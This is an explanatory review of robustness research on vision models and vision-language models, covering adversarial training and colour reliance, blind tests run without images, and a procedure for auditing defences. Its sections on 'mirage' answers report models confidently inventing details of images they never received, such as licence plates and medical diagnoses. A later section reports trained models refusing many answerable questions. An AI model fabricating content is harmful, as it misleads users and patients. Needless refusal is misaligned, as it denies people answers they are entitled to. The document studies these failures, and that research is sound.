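In grayscale, the adversarially trained network scored 13 points below the ordinary one. If it had kept 84% of its accuracy, as the ordinary network did, it would have scored about 56%. Its lower starting accuracy therefore explains about half the gap, and a greater loss from removing colour explains the rest. Hue rotation gave a similar result, with the ordinary network scoring 61.8% and the adversarially trained one 50.6%, averaged over ten angles.

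According to the paper, tiny pixel changes mostly disturb fine texture, and a network that learns to rely less on texture may rely more on colour. The training attack could change each colour channel by at most 8 levels out of 255, so it never exposed the network to anything like a hue rotation.

However, the networks also differed in their data augmentation. The team trained the ordinary network with RandAugment, which randomly alters images, including their colours. They left it out of adversarial training to avoid interfering with the attack. Gray and recoloured images were therefore probably less familiar to the adversarially trained network. Carletti and colleagues' border test supports the same conclusion with different networks, so RandAugment is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

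The adversarially trained network also had the strongest preference for shape in the cue-conflict test, at 0.57 compared with 0.21 for the ordinary network. Yet it scored lower than the ordinary network on pictures that contained little except shape, with 4.4% against 10.8% on edge drawings and 29.8% against 41.4% on pure black-and-white versions. It had learned to favour shape over texture without getting better at recognising objects by shape.

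### Learning from a camera that records no colour

The last row of the table is the edge-trained classifier from earlier sections. An event camera reports only changes in brightness at each pixel, so its recordings consist mostly of moving edges and contain no colour. The team took a network that others had trained on event recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor, and used it as a "teacher" for a network that classifies ordinary colour photographs. This technique, called knowledge distillation, trains the "student" network to match the teacher's probabilities as well as the correct labels. The student minimises

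L = (1 − α) · CE + α · T² · KL

CE is the usual penalty for giving the correct category a low probability. KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The temperature T, set to 3, evens out both sets of probabilities so that less likely categories count for more. With α at 0.2, the labels still had a large influence, which was necessary because the teacher was right only 48% of the time.

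The student lost 4 points of accuracy on normal photographs but was more robust to grayscale and hue rotation. It also became more dependent on layout. In a comparison using a stronger training recipe, the ordinary network kept 71% of its accuracy when images were cut into a 4 × 4 grid and the pieces shuffled, while the event-distilled network kept 53%.

A teacher trained on grayscale photographs produced the same retained accuracy as event data without lowering accuracy on colour images, so a model doesn't need event data to learn to do without colour. With a teacher trained on colour photographs, retained accuracy stayed at 0.84, so distillation alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the student in the grayscale version also seems to have been shown gray images, which would have made the test images familiar.

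### Why an attacker can make a shortcut worth using

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, used a linear model to explain how adversarial training could increase reliance on a shortcut. The model predicts a number y as a weighted sum of the input features. *Core* features determine y, apart from random noise. *Spurious* features correlate with the core ones but add no information about y once those are known, so the best weight for each spurious feature is zero when there is no attacker.

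An attacker can now change the features x by adding δ, as long as the size of δ is at most ε. There are three common ways to measure that size, called norms:

- **l1:** the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs
- **l2:** the square root of the sum of the squared changes
- **l∞:** the largest single change

With weights w, the worst squared error the attacker can cause is

( |y − w·x| + ε‖w‖_q )²

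The first term is the ordinary error. The second is the most the attacker can add to it, which depends on the size of the weights, ‖w‖_q. This is the largest absolute weight for an l1 attack, the square root of the sum of the squared weights for an l2 attack, and the sum of the absolute weights for an l∞ attack.

Suppose a core feature, a spurious feature and y all equal 1. The model predicts y correctly whether it puts all its weight on the core feature or splits the weight equally between the two features. These two weightings differ in how much error each attack can add.

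| Weights (core, spurious) | l1 attack | l2 attack | l∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | ε | ε | ε |
| ½ and ½ | 0.5ε | 0.71ε | ε |

Under l1 and l2, the attacker has a fixed total amount of change to divide among the features, so spreading the weight across them reduces the harm. Spreading the weight doesn't help under l∞, because the attacker can change every feature by ε at once.

The l∞ result changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale, because a change of fixed size matters less to a feature with large values. For example, if the spurious feature equals 3 whenever the core feature equals 1, a weight of ⅓ on the spurious feature alone gives the right prediction, and an l∞ attacker can change that prediction by at most ε/3.

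This example exaggerates the benefit because the two features always agree. When they sometimes disagree, putting weight on the spurious feature increases ordinary error, and training has to balance that against protection from the attack. Moayeri and colleagues calculated the best weights for two core and three spurious features. As ε grew, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose under l1 and l2, but under l∞ it rose only when the team scaled those features up. When the team weakened the correlation in the test data, performance fell more for models that used all the features than for models restricted to the core ones.

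### Backgrounds in real photographs

Moayeri and colleagues next tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers: ResNet18 and ResNet50 models, each trained against l2 and l∞ attacks at five strengths. They used the ImageNet-9 images with swapped backgrounds to measure the *background gap*, the accuracy lost when random backgrounds replace matching ones.

Nine of the ten l2-trained networks had a larger background gap than the ordinary network of the same architecture. One l2-trained ResNet50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet50. Only five of the ten l∞-trained networks had larger gaps, which is not evidence of a general increase.

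On Waterbirds, the team trained a new final layer on each network to separate land birds from water birds. In 95% of the training images, the background matched the type of bird. All ten l2-trained networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary networks when the background didn't match, and so did six of the ten l∞-trained networks. These twenty networks share two architectures, so their results aren't fully independent, but the gaps also grew almost steadily with the strength of the training attack, which is unlikely to have happened by chance.

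Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to either the object or its surroundings. Both kinds of adversarial training made networks relatively more sensitive to noise in the surroundings on a dataset with ten categories, but only l2 training did so with 1,000 categories. They suspect that the scale of the background cue explains the difference. When there are only ten categories with very different backgrounds, an attacker has to change a background a lot to make it suggest another category, whereas a small change may be enough when there are 1,000. This fits the linear model, but nobody measured the scale of the backgrounds directly.

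A corruption benchmark would not have revealed any of this. ImageNet-C corrupts the whole image but leaves the background in place, so a network that relies on water to recognise a fish can still do so. The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ordinary accuracy was roughly the same for all the networks. ObjectNet consists of photographs of household objects that people took in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, angles and positions. The ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ordinary accuracy was lower for adversarially trained networks. Some of that loss may come from the angles and positions, so the swapped backgrounds are better evidence about background reliance.

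A network can score higher on a robustness test by using a shortcut that the test set shares with the training set. In an artificial example, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that most pictures in five categories were slightly redder and most in the other five slightly greener. They varied how reliably the tint predicted the category, trained networks on each version, and tested them on images with the same pattern. A more reliable tint improved accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as it improved accuracy on unattacked images.

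Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which the effect reverses. They trained a linear classifier, altered the training data to mislead it, and trained a second classifier on the altered data. They then tested the second classifier on data where the spurious feature no longer predicted the answer. In their model, the outcome depends on how closely that feature follows the label in training and how easily each feature separates the two categories. They measure the ease of separation by

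m = μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ

where μ is the distance from the midpoint to each category's average and Σ is the spread within a category.

When the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core feature and closely followed the label, both l2 and l∞ alterations made the second classifier less accurate than one trained on the original data. But l∞ alterations could improve accuracy when the correlation was moderate, or when it was strong and the core feature was easier to separate. The l2 alterations gave no consistent improvement. Standard adversarial training produced similar patterns. These results might help explain why the l∞-trained networks had mixed results on backgrounds. However, Wang and colleagues used only synthetic data and linear classifiers, and note that separability is hard to measure in real images.

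### Removing colour on purpose

Converting every image to grayscale before classification is an obvious defence to try against attacks that change colours. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) tested it against an attack that applies one colour change to the whole picture, such as making every red a little lighter. The attack limits how far any colour can shift and shifts similar colours in similar ways, so the result still looks natural. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without the grayscale conversion, and with and without adversarial training against this attack.

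| Classifier | Normal images (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, colour | 92.2 | 3.0 |
| Undefended, grayscale | 88.3 | 4.1 |
| Adversarially trained, colour | 88.7 | 45.8 |
| Adversarially trained, grayscale | 85.8 | 38.9 |

Grayscale conversion barely helped the undefended classifier and made the adversarially trained one worse. It failed because the attack can change brightness as well as hue. Only brightness is left after conversion, and changing it could still fool the undefended classifier almost every time.

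Adversarial training against ordinary pixel changes worked better, with 50.6% accuracy under the colour attack. This is compatible with the poor results under hue rotation in *The Shape of Events*, because a network can resist small colour changes and still rely heavily on colour. Laidlaw and Feizi's attack changes each colour only slightly, while hue rotation can turn red into cyan.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that shifts an image's colour by tiny distances and leaves its brightness unchanged. The attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier 98% of the time. Converting images to grayscale should therefore remove the attack, but it also lowered accuracy on normal images from 93.7% to 86.3%. On normal images from a second set, taken from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, accuracy fell from 92.6%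 to 79.5%.

Removing colour lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 7.4 points in Aydin and colleagues' test, compared with 3.9 for Laidlaw and Feizi's undefended classifier. One likely reason is that Laidlaw and Feizi trained their classifier on grayscale images, whereas Aydin and colleagues seem to have converted the images only for testing.

### Classes that need colour

An average over many categories can also hide the harm from colour augmentation. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that RandAugment raised a vision transformer's average ImageNet accuracy by about 0.5% but lowered accuracy by about 4% in a minority of categories. For example, if 50 of 1,000 categories each lost 4 points and the other 950 each gained 0.74, the average would still rise by half a point. RandAugment also shifts and distorts images, so colour changes may not explain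 all of the losses.

The same paper tested colour jitter separately, applying a mild setting to half of the training images. Average accuracy rose by 0.1%, but the network confused some pairs of categories more often. Stronger or more frequent jitter lowered average accuracy.

Models may need colour to classify flowers. *Beyond Cropping and Rotation* (2026) describes a method for finding good combinations of augmentations, many of which use generative models to redraw the training images. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, a combination the team designed by hand to preserve colour beat every combination the search found. The team suspects that colour is the most important feature for classifying flowers. But the handmade combination also rotated some flowers in three dimensions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of colour.

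A poor score on flowers can have causes other than the loss of colour cues. *The Shape of Events* froze each trained network and fitted a new final layer for each of 19 other datasets. The adversarially trained network scored 9.4 points below the ordinary one on flowers and 3.4 points below it on birds, even though it seems to rely on colour more than the ordinary one does. It may have lost sensitivity to the fine texture that helps separate similar species. On CIFAR-100, whose tiny images contain little fine detail, it scored 14.6 points above the ordinary network.

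Developers have to limit colour augmentation when the model's task is to identify colours. Orrú, Foggiatto and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Vehicle Color Recognition in Long-Tailed Surveillance Scenarios*, trained models to name the colours of vehicles in images from police cameras. They limited hue shifts to 10 degrees in either direction, about 2.8% of the range, whereas the jitter that damaged the robot model went up to 180 degrees. They also inspected altered images to check that the colours still looked right.

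Strong colour augmentation can also help. *SAM3 Self-Distillation for Fine-Grained GOOSE 2D Semantic Segmentation* (2026) is about labelling every pixel in off-road scenes, for example as a type of vegetation or ground. The same place may be green in summer and white in winter. Random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, each applied or skipped independently, gave the largest improvement of anything the team tried. Relying less on colour probably helps with this task, although the higher score doesn't show how much the model's use of colour changed.

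### Robust encoders in vision-language models

Many VLMs use CLIP as their vision encoder, and developers can make it more robust with further adversarial training. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared six such encoders with standard CLIP and other models. The robust versions had comparable accuracy on ImageNet but did worse than standard CLIP on two harder sets of photographs. They averaged 34.2% on ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs that ResNet-50s consistently got wrong, and 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading words attached, such as a cat with a "dog" label.

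These tests don't show which cue the robust encoders lost. If adversarial training had only stopped them from reading small text, the labels should have misled them less. They may still have read the words but recognised the objects less well. Blurring the pictures by different amounts, and separately covering the labels, would help distinguish a loss of fine detail from a greater reliance on text.

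How developers add the robust encoder also matters. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied LLaVA, an open VLM built on CLIP. The usual approach keeps the robust encoder's output close to the original CLIP's so that the existing language model can still use it. They found that this limits how robust the encoder can become, and instead trained LLaVA to use encoders adversarially trained on large collections of captioned images. Accuracy on questions about attacked images was 11.7 points higher on average than with the usual approach.

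Adversarial training of the whole VLM helped further if its encoder was already robust, but lowered performance on both normal and attacked images if training started from standard CLIP.

Malik and colleagues also tested a defence that needs no retraining, which applies strong random transformations to each image before the VLM receives it. Against attackers who didn't know about the transformations, this raised performance from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on normal images. The loss could still be larger than average on questions about small print or exact shades, if the transformations blur details or shift colours.

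## What happens when a vision-language model is not given the image?

In a blind test, a vision-language model gets the questions without the images. If it still does much better than guessing, the answers must be partly predictable from the wording of the questions or from general knowledge. Researchers mainly use blind tests to check benchmarks, but the tests also show whether a model detects that the images are missing.

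### Ways to withhold the image

The simplest method is to send only the text. Some experimenters send a gray canvas, a black one or random noise instead. None of these gives the model any visual information about the question, but models respond to them differently. Ye and colleagues asked a seven-billion-parameter model for the coordinates of points in a plot. When they sent a gray canvas, it answered 0 every time, which was never correct. It refused to answer only when they sent no image. Both responses scored zero in that test. But on a four-option multiple-choice test, always picking the same letter would score about 25%, while refusing would score zero.

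Some models refuse far more often than others. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions without the images. gpt-5-nano failed to give a readable choice 67.5% of the time, up from 10.3% with images. Ristretto-3B failed only 1.1% of the time without them.

The wording of the prompt matters too. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.1 without images on the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, using two prompts. The first didn't mention that the image was missing, while the second said so and told the model to guess. GPT-5.1 did better with the first prompt in 23 subjects and worse in 5. The team suggest that a model that behaves as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess. But the second prompt also told the model to give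 reasons, so the prompts differed in more than one way.

Partial masking is a different test because it leaves some of the picture visible. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The models' accuracy was 94% to 98% with the full picture and 50% to 57% with none. With three quarters of the picture blacked out, they still scored 76% to 81%. With the picture mixed with noise at a strength of 0.75, they scored 54% to 75%.

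The team take the high scores on masked pictures as a sign that the benchmark doesn't test detailed vision. That may be true, but a quarter of a kitchen photograph can be enough to guess that the full photograph has a fork in it. The models needed some of the picture, since they did little better than chance without it.

Lan and colleagues also added "unknown" as a possible answer. Qwen3-VL-32B gave this answer for 81% of the noisy pictures and 5% of the mostly black ones, but never when there was no picture. Some other models almost never gave it under any condition.

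In a more specific test, the team blacked out only the object in question. The models answered "yes" for 93% to 99% of the intact pictures and for 67% to 94% of the masked ones. The outline of the mask may have revealed what the object was. A black box, which hides the outline and some of the surroundings, lowered the range to 44% to 84%. When the team used an image generator to replace the object with something else, six models still answered "yes" 27% to 63% of the time. A few pictures may have contained a second example of the object, but the models were probably also inferring its presence from the scene.

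### What text-only scores show about benchmarks

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, checked 18 widely used benchmarks containing 23,250 questions. They gave the question text alone to five models from different companies, eight times per question. The models got 66.7% right on AI2D, a benchmark about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which covers university subjects. Random guessing would get about 26% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions right.

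The team then removed every question that the models answered correctly without the image more than half the time, or more than 80% of the time for yes/no questions. This removed 40.7% of all questions. They also removed questions that nearly every model got right with the image, and questions with faulty answers or wording. Only 15.7% of MMMU remained after all three filters. The average score of 27 models dropped by 20.3%, but their ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.98).

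Another benchmark, MMStar, was designed to avoid this problem by excluding questions that language models could answer without the image. To test how well this had worked, Degtiarev and colleagues ran three models on all 1,500 questions with and without images. On 303 questions (20.2%), the same number of models answered correctly with the image as without it.

Some of these ties would happen by chance. Suppose a single model gets 60% of questions right with images and 30% without, and the two results are unrelated. It would be right both times on 18% of the questions and wrong both times on 28%. The image would seem to add nothing for 46% of the questions, even though it doubles the model's accuracy.

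To estimate how many ties would occur by chance, the team shuffled the blind results among the questions, so that each question's score with the image was compared with another question's blind score. They kept the three models' blind results for each question together, which preserved any tendency of the models to succeed or fail on the same questions. Ties averaged 17.0% over 999 shuffles, and no shuffle produced as many as the real data. The real data exceeded that average by 3.2 percentage points, or about 48 questions.

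Even among the 303 questions, models cannot answer most from the text alone. All three models were wrong on 164 of them with and without the image, and all three were right without it on only 26. The excess was largest in mathematics (6.6 points) and in science and technology (7.5 points), where models could plausibly use knowledge instead of the image.

These figures depend on which models are included. Without gpt-5-nano, the share of ties rose to 34.4% and the excess to 7.7 points. Two models tie more easily than three, but gpt-5-nano's many refusals probably also made the images seem more necessary than they were.

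### Allowing for guessing

Retained accuracy can be misleading when guessing alone gives a high score, as the earlier comparison of BLINK and MathVerse showed. The table adds two benchmarks that Ye and colleagues tested with the same three-billion-parameter model, using multiple-choice questions.

| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Guessing | Retained accuracy | Chance-corrected retention |
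|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.377 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 0.465 | 0.394 | 0.260 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMVP | 0.660 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| MMStar | 0.554 | 0.261 | 0.269 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

Without images, the model beat guessing by 13 points on MathVerse but only 3 on BLINK. The 95% intervals for the corrected figures, 0.57 to 0.74 for MathVerse and 0.09 to 0.45 for BLINK, don't overlap. On MMVP, which has two options per question, the model scored exactly 50% without images, the same as guessing, but this was still three quarters of its accuracy with images.

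Asadi and colleagues report that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images, averaged over six benchmarks, but they didn't correct for guessing. For example, on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of the questions correctly with images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. If all the questions have five options, correcting for guessing lowers this to 57%, which is still high.

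The team also found that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them. On a yes/no benchmark, this is true of any model that gets half the answers right by guessing, because the images can add at most another 50 percentage points.

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the models being compared answered correctly without the image. On MicroVQA it removed 77% of the questions. Luck could account for much of this, since at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would be right on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³). With images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions, less than the 20% expected from guessing. This can happen because B-Clean keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image, so whenever the image doesn't change its answer, it is wrong again. Asadi and colleagues warn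 that scores on the cleaned benchmarks are only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. Yuan and colleagues reduced the effect of luck by sampling several answers per question and removing only questions where the share of correct answers was above a threshold.

Researchers can also write questions that are very hard to answer without the image. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, collected 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks, including AI2D. Six open models answered the original questions correctly 40% to 69% of the time with the images and 5% to 9% without them. A language model graded the answers. The low scores without images suggest that the models were not given answer options, and refusals may also have lowered those scores.

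The team also had Gemini-2.5-Pro write new questions from the images alone, so that the wording would give away as little as possible. These were much harder, and five of the six open models scored 10% to 16% even with the image. But human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of Gemini's answers, so questions written this way need careful checking.

### Learning from gray canvases

The gray-canvas experiments by Ye and colleagues, described at the start, showed that a model can depend on images at test time even if it learned little from them in its latest training. Their training method samples five answers to each geometry problem and reinforces the ones that score better than the rest.

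When tested with real images, the three-billion-parameter model improved 52% as much after training on gray canvases as it did after training on real images. The figure was 57% for training with no image and 72% for training on written descriptions of the images. The seven-billion-parameter model answered 141 of 601 questions correctly before training, 290 after training on real images and 257 after training on gray canvases. The gain from gray canvases was therefore 116 correct answers, or 78% of the 149 gained from real images. The 95% interval, 64% to 92%, reflects only the choice of test questions, because the team trained the larger model once on each kind of image.

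Like the smaller model, the larger one still needed images at test time after training on gray canvases. When it was also tested on gray canvases, it got only 79 problems right.

To check whether the training mostly taught the models to state their answers in a readable form, the team looked at the 497 problems for which the smaller model had already given a readable answer before training. On these, training with gray canvases still produced 51% of the gain from training with real images. The two kinds of training also improved the model about equally at reading a value from a plot when an arrow marked the right point. The training probably made the model better at using visual skills it already had.

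### Catching a lost skill with pairs of images

The gain on geometry problems hid a weakness in locating things. Ye and colleagues found it with a test made of 600 pairs of plots. Both plots in a pair come with the same question, but one fact differs, so the right answer differs too. For example, point K8 might lie at (−1, −1) in one plot and at (6, −1) in the other. If the question is about K8's x-coordinate, the right answers are −1 and 6. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly:

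pair accuracy = pairs with both answers right / all pairs

A model that ignores the image and always picks its most likely answer will give the same answer for both plots in a pair. It can be right about at most one of them, so its pair accuracy is zero. The test therefore doesn't need a correction for bias towards one answer.

The team trained the smaller model on real geometry images for 400 steps, in two runs. The table shows its accuracy on geometry problems and its pair accuracy at locating named points.

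| Training steps | Geometry, run 1 | Geometry, run 2 | Named points, run 1 | Named points, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.477 | 0.465 |
| 200 | 0.483 | 0.496 | 0.450 | 0.447 |
| 400 | 0.436 | 0.453 | 0.407 | 0.413 |

By the end, the model solved about two and a half times as many geometry problems as at the start, but its score for finding a named point had fallen by 4 to 5 points. The geometry score alone would not have shown this loss. The loss is small, but the 95% intervals exclude zero in both runs.

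The cause is unclear. These runs lasted longer than the 100-step experiments, used less carefully filtered data and a different reward, and trained the vision encoder, which the team had previously frozen. A larger model trained on real images for 100 steps became slightly better at finding named points.

The three 100-step runs on gray canvases each lost 45 to 51 pairs that the model had solved before training, and 39 of these pairs were the same in all three runs. Of 40 plots that all three got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer on 39, often a number that was one too high or had the wrong sign. At least one run trained on real images also gave that answer on 29 of those 39. Something other than the training images must have caused these errors.

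Ye and colleagues then designed training questions that the model couldn't answer without searching the image. Each question asked for the x-coordinate of a point that was described but not named, such as the lowest point in the plot. They tested a seven-billion-parameter model on new plots with 20 points, more than in any training plot. Accuracy rose from 0.425 to 0.740 after 30 training steps and 0.875 after 100. Pair accuracy for named points rose from 0.768 to 0.948. Training on gray canvases brought essentially no improvement on either task.

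The team also trained a version on the real images with a written description of each plot in the prompt, so the model could often find the answer in the text. It earned almost the same reward in training, but when tested with images alone it had gained only 0.120, compared with 0.323 for the version without descriptions. Including an image in the training data is therefore not enough to make a model learn from it. All of these questions used computer-drawn plots, and the approach may be harder to apply to photographs, where it is less obvious what a model can guess.

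### Describing images that were never there

A blind test that counts only correct answers doesn't measure whether the model points out that the image is missing, which matters to users. Asadi and colleagues call an answer a *mirage* when it confidently describes an image the model never received.

In one study, researchers wrote 200 questions about images, covering 20 subjects, and sent them to models without any image. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave mirage answers, which describe an image that was not provided, more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro made up a Texas licence plate number. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The models date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

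Mirage answers became more common when the prompt told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, and most models then gave them 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat apps were more likely than the APIs to point out the missing image, but they stopped doing so when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

The team also asked Gemini-3-Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. It named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or failed to give a diagnosis. Melanoma and a type of heart attack were among the common answers. The team had stated in the prompt that one image was attached, which gave the model a reason to assume so. But the same could happen in a hospital system if an upload failed and the software still reported an attachment.

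In another experiment, the team trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the benchmark, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with. It also beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, though they hadn't had 100,000 example questions to learn from. As with other models trained on reduced inputs, its success shows that the questions contain patterns that predict the answers, but it doesn't show that the other models used those patterns.

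Mirages are harder to identify when an image is present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) tries to identify them by comparing a model's answers with and without the image, labelling the suspicious ones, and testing whether the model's internal activations predict the label. The label is only a proxy, because a model that gives the same answer both times might still have used the image when it had one.

### Teaching models to decline

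Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Training penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image, and let H stand for the remaining uncertainty. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher average penalty than the best one that uses it, by

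H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Suppose the image always settles a yes/no question. If the wording gives no clue to the answer, ignoring the image raises the model's prediction loss by one bit per question. If the wording makes one answer 90% likely, the increase is only 0.47 bits. The better the wording predicts the answer, the less the model gains in training from using the image. Ordinary training data also never contain a missing or wrong image, so the model isn't trained to handle either. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model fills the gap with the kind of image that usually goes with the question.

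Their method, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the link between the vision encoder and the language model to match questions with the right images. The second trains the language model on four versions of each question: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind, and an image from a different field. The model learns to answer the version with the right image and decline the other three.

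The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 new questions, averaged over four training runs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage answers, black image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirage answers, image from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirage answers, wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Refusals, right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The method eliminated almost all mirages with black images but was much less effective when, for example, one patient's X-ray replaced another's. Across ten models, overall mirage rates fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Both sets of figures are probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers flagged more mirages than human reviewers did.

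The models also refuse questions they could answer. One trained copy of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but refused 44.3% of the questions that came with the right image. Another copy, trained the same way with a different random seed, refused only 6.2%.

The team also tried leaving out some of the training examples. When trained with only right and black images, the model declined black ones every time but gave mirage answers to 92% of the questions with wrong images. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about the right image left the overall mirage rate at 77%. The training had to include examples of declining wrong images, but these images could be chosen at random.

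This kind of training affects later ablation tests. As the team blurred the correct images more heavily, the trained Qwen model went from declining 29% of questions to declining 63%. A lower score on blurred images may mean that the model is declining to guess, so experimenters should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

### When colour makes a model worse

Removing the whole image can't show whether something in it was misleading the model. Removing one cue sometimes can. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ColorBench*, tested 32 vision-language models on ten kinds of question about colour, and then repeated the test with the pictures in grayscale. They measured the relative change in accuracy:

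(A_full − A_red) / A_full

This is 1 minus retained accuracy, so it is positive when the model does worse in grayscale and negative when it does better.

Most models did worse in grayscale on most of the tasks. But most did better at finding camouflaged objects, which similar colours help to hide, and at comparing colours in optical illusions, where the surroundings distort how a colour looks. Grayscale conversion may weaken the misleading contrast while leaving differences in brightness for the model to compare.

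For these tasks, retained accuracy is above 1. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a model doesn't need colour for the task and that colour may even mislead it. But the model's answers change when colour is removed, so it may still be relying on colour and doing worse because of it.

The size of the effect for any one model is uncertain. Most models scored 30% to 50% on the illusions when shown them in colour, and each question had three to six options, so a few lucky guesses could change the ratio a lot. The direction is more convincing because most of the 32 models shared it, although many come from the same families. On two other tasks, counting colours and reading numbers in colour-blindness plates, about half the models improved and half got worse. Most of the open models scored below 30% on the plates even in colour, so many of those changes may be noise.

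Averaging over all ten tasks would understate the effect of colour on the models, because the improvements would cancel some of the losses.

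## How should a model be audited before and after a defence?

An audit runs the same tests on a model before and after a defence to find cues that the model has stopped using or has come to depend on. A better score under attack isn't enough, because it can hide the loss of a cue. When Watanabe and colleagues had their robot choose between a red and a blue ball under the spotlight attack, the model trained with broad colour jitter succeeded 37.5% of the time and the undefended model 21.3%. The loss of colour as a cue only became obvious in normal light, where the defended model scored 30 points lower than the undefended one. An audit therefore needs tasks that depend on each cue, run without an attack.

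### The procedure

1. List the cues that the deployed model will need. Go through the decisions it has to make and ask what in the image settles each one. A street-scene model might need colour for signals, fine detail for road signs and layout for lanes. Add any cue it shouldn't use, such as the background.
2. Build two tasks for each cue, one that is impossible without the cue and one that doesn't need it. To check the first, remove the cue and make sure the undefended model falls to chance.
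3. Choose two operations that remove or disrupt the cue in different ways, and about three strengths for each operation that has a strength setting.
4. Run the undefended and defended models on the same images, with the same preprocessing, prompts and scoring.
5. Add controls: random regions for masks, a repeat run on unaltered images if the model's answers vary, and an automatic check that each operation changed the images.
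6. Set the thresholds before testing the defended model. For example, investigate a cue if the effect of removing it changes by more than 3 points, and reject the defence if accuracy on the cue-dependent task falls by more than 10.
7. Confirm every warning on the cue-dependent task with the cue present. Run this task even if there was no warning, when the cue matters for safety.

Burgert and colleagues also used two operations for each cue: patch shuffling and rotation for shape, bilateral filtering and Gaussian blur for texture, and grayscale and channel shuffling for colour. It helps if one operation removes the cue and the other replaces it with a wrong one. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) did this with sound, using a model that answers questions about videos of musical performances. The model scored 82.1% with the right soundtrack and 80.9% with silence,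 a difference small enough to be chance. It scored 77.5% with another video's soundtrack, so it was using the sound.

Lin needed the check in step 5. An early result appeared to show that adding speech transcripts helped a model answer questions about crime and violence in video clips, but no transcripts existed for those clips, so the software had added nothing. When Lin produced the transcripts and put them after the question, accuracy fell by 10 points on one dataset and 13 on the other. Degtiarev and colleagues found a different bug in their own audit software, which had filled in missing model answers from the answer key. After the bug was fixed, the number of questions on which all the models contradicted the key rose elevenfold.

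The audit should exclude images that the developers used to tune the defence. In Lin's study, a combined gain of 4.7 points was only 1.6 points on questions outside the 200 used for development.

A defence meant to remove a shortcut may also reduce accuracy on images where the shortcut gave the right answer. Wang and Lu therefore report accuracy on those images alongside accuracy in the worst-performing group.

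### Comparing the two drops

For each cue and each task, the audit compares how much accuracy the two models lose when the cue disappears:

D = (defended, full − defended, reduced) − (undefended, full − undefended, reduced)

This is a difference of differences. If the undefended model loses 12 points in grayscale and the defended one loses 5, D is −7.

A negative D means removing the cue hurts the defended model less than the undefended one. The defended model may have stopped using the cue, or it may still use the cue but have learned to manage without it. Training on similar altered images can also produce a negative D by making them familiar. So can a general loss of accuracy, because a model that already does badly has less accuracy to lose. In the simulated tasks of Watanabe and colleagues, D for grayscale was −82, −80 and −56 points, which was a strong warning but didn't show which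 of these explanations was right.

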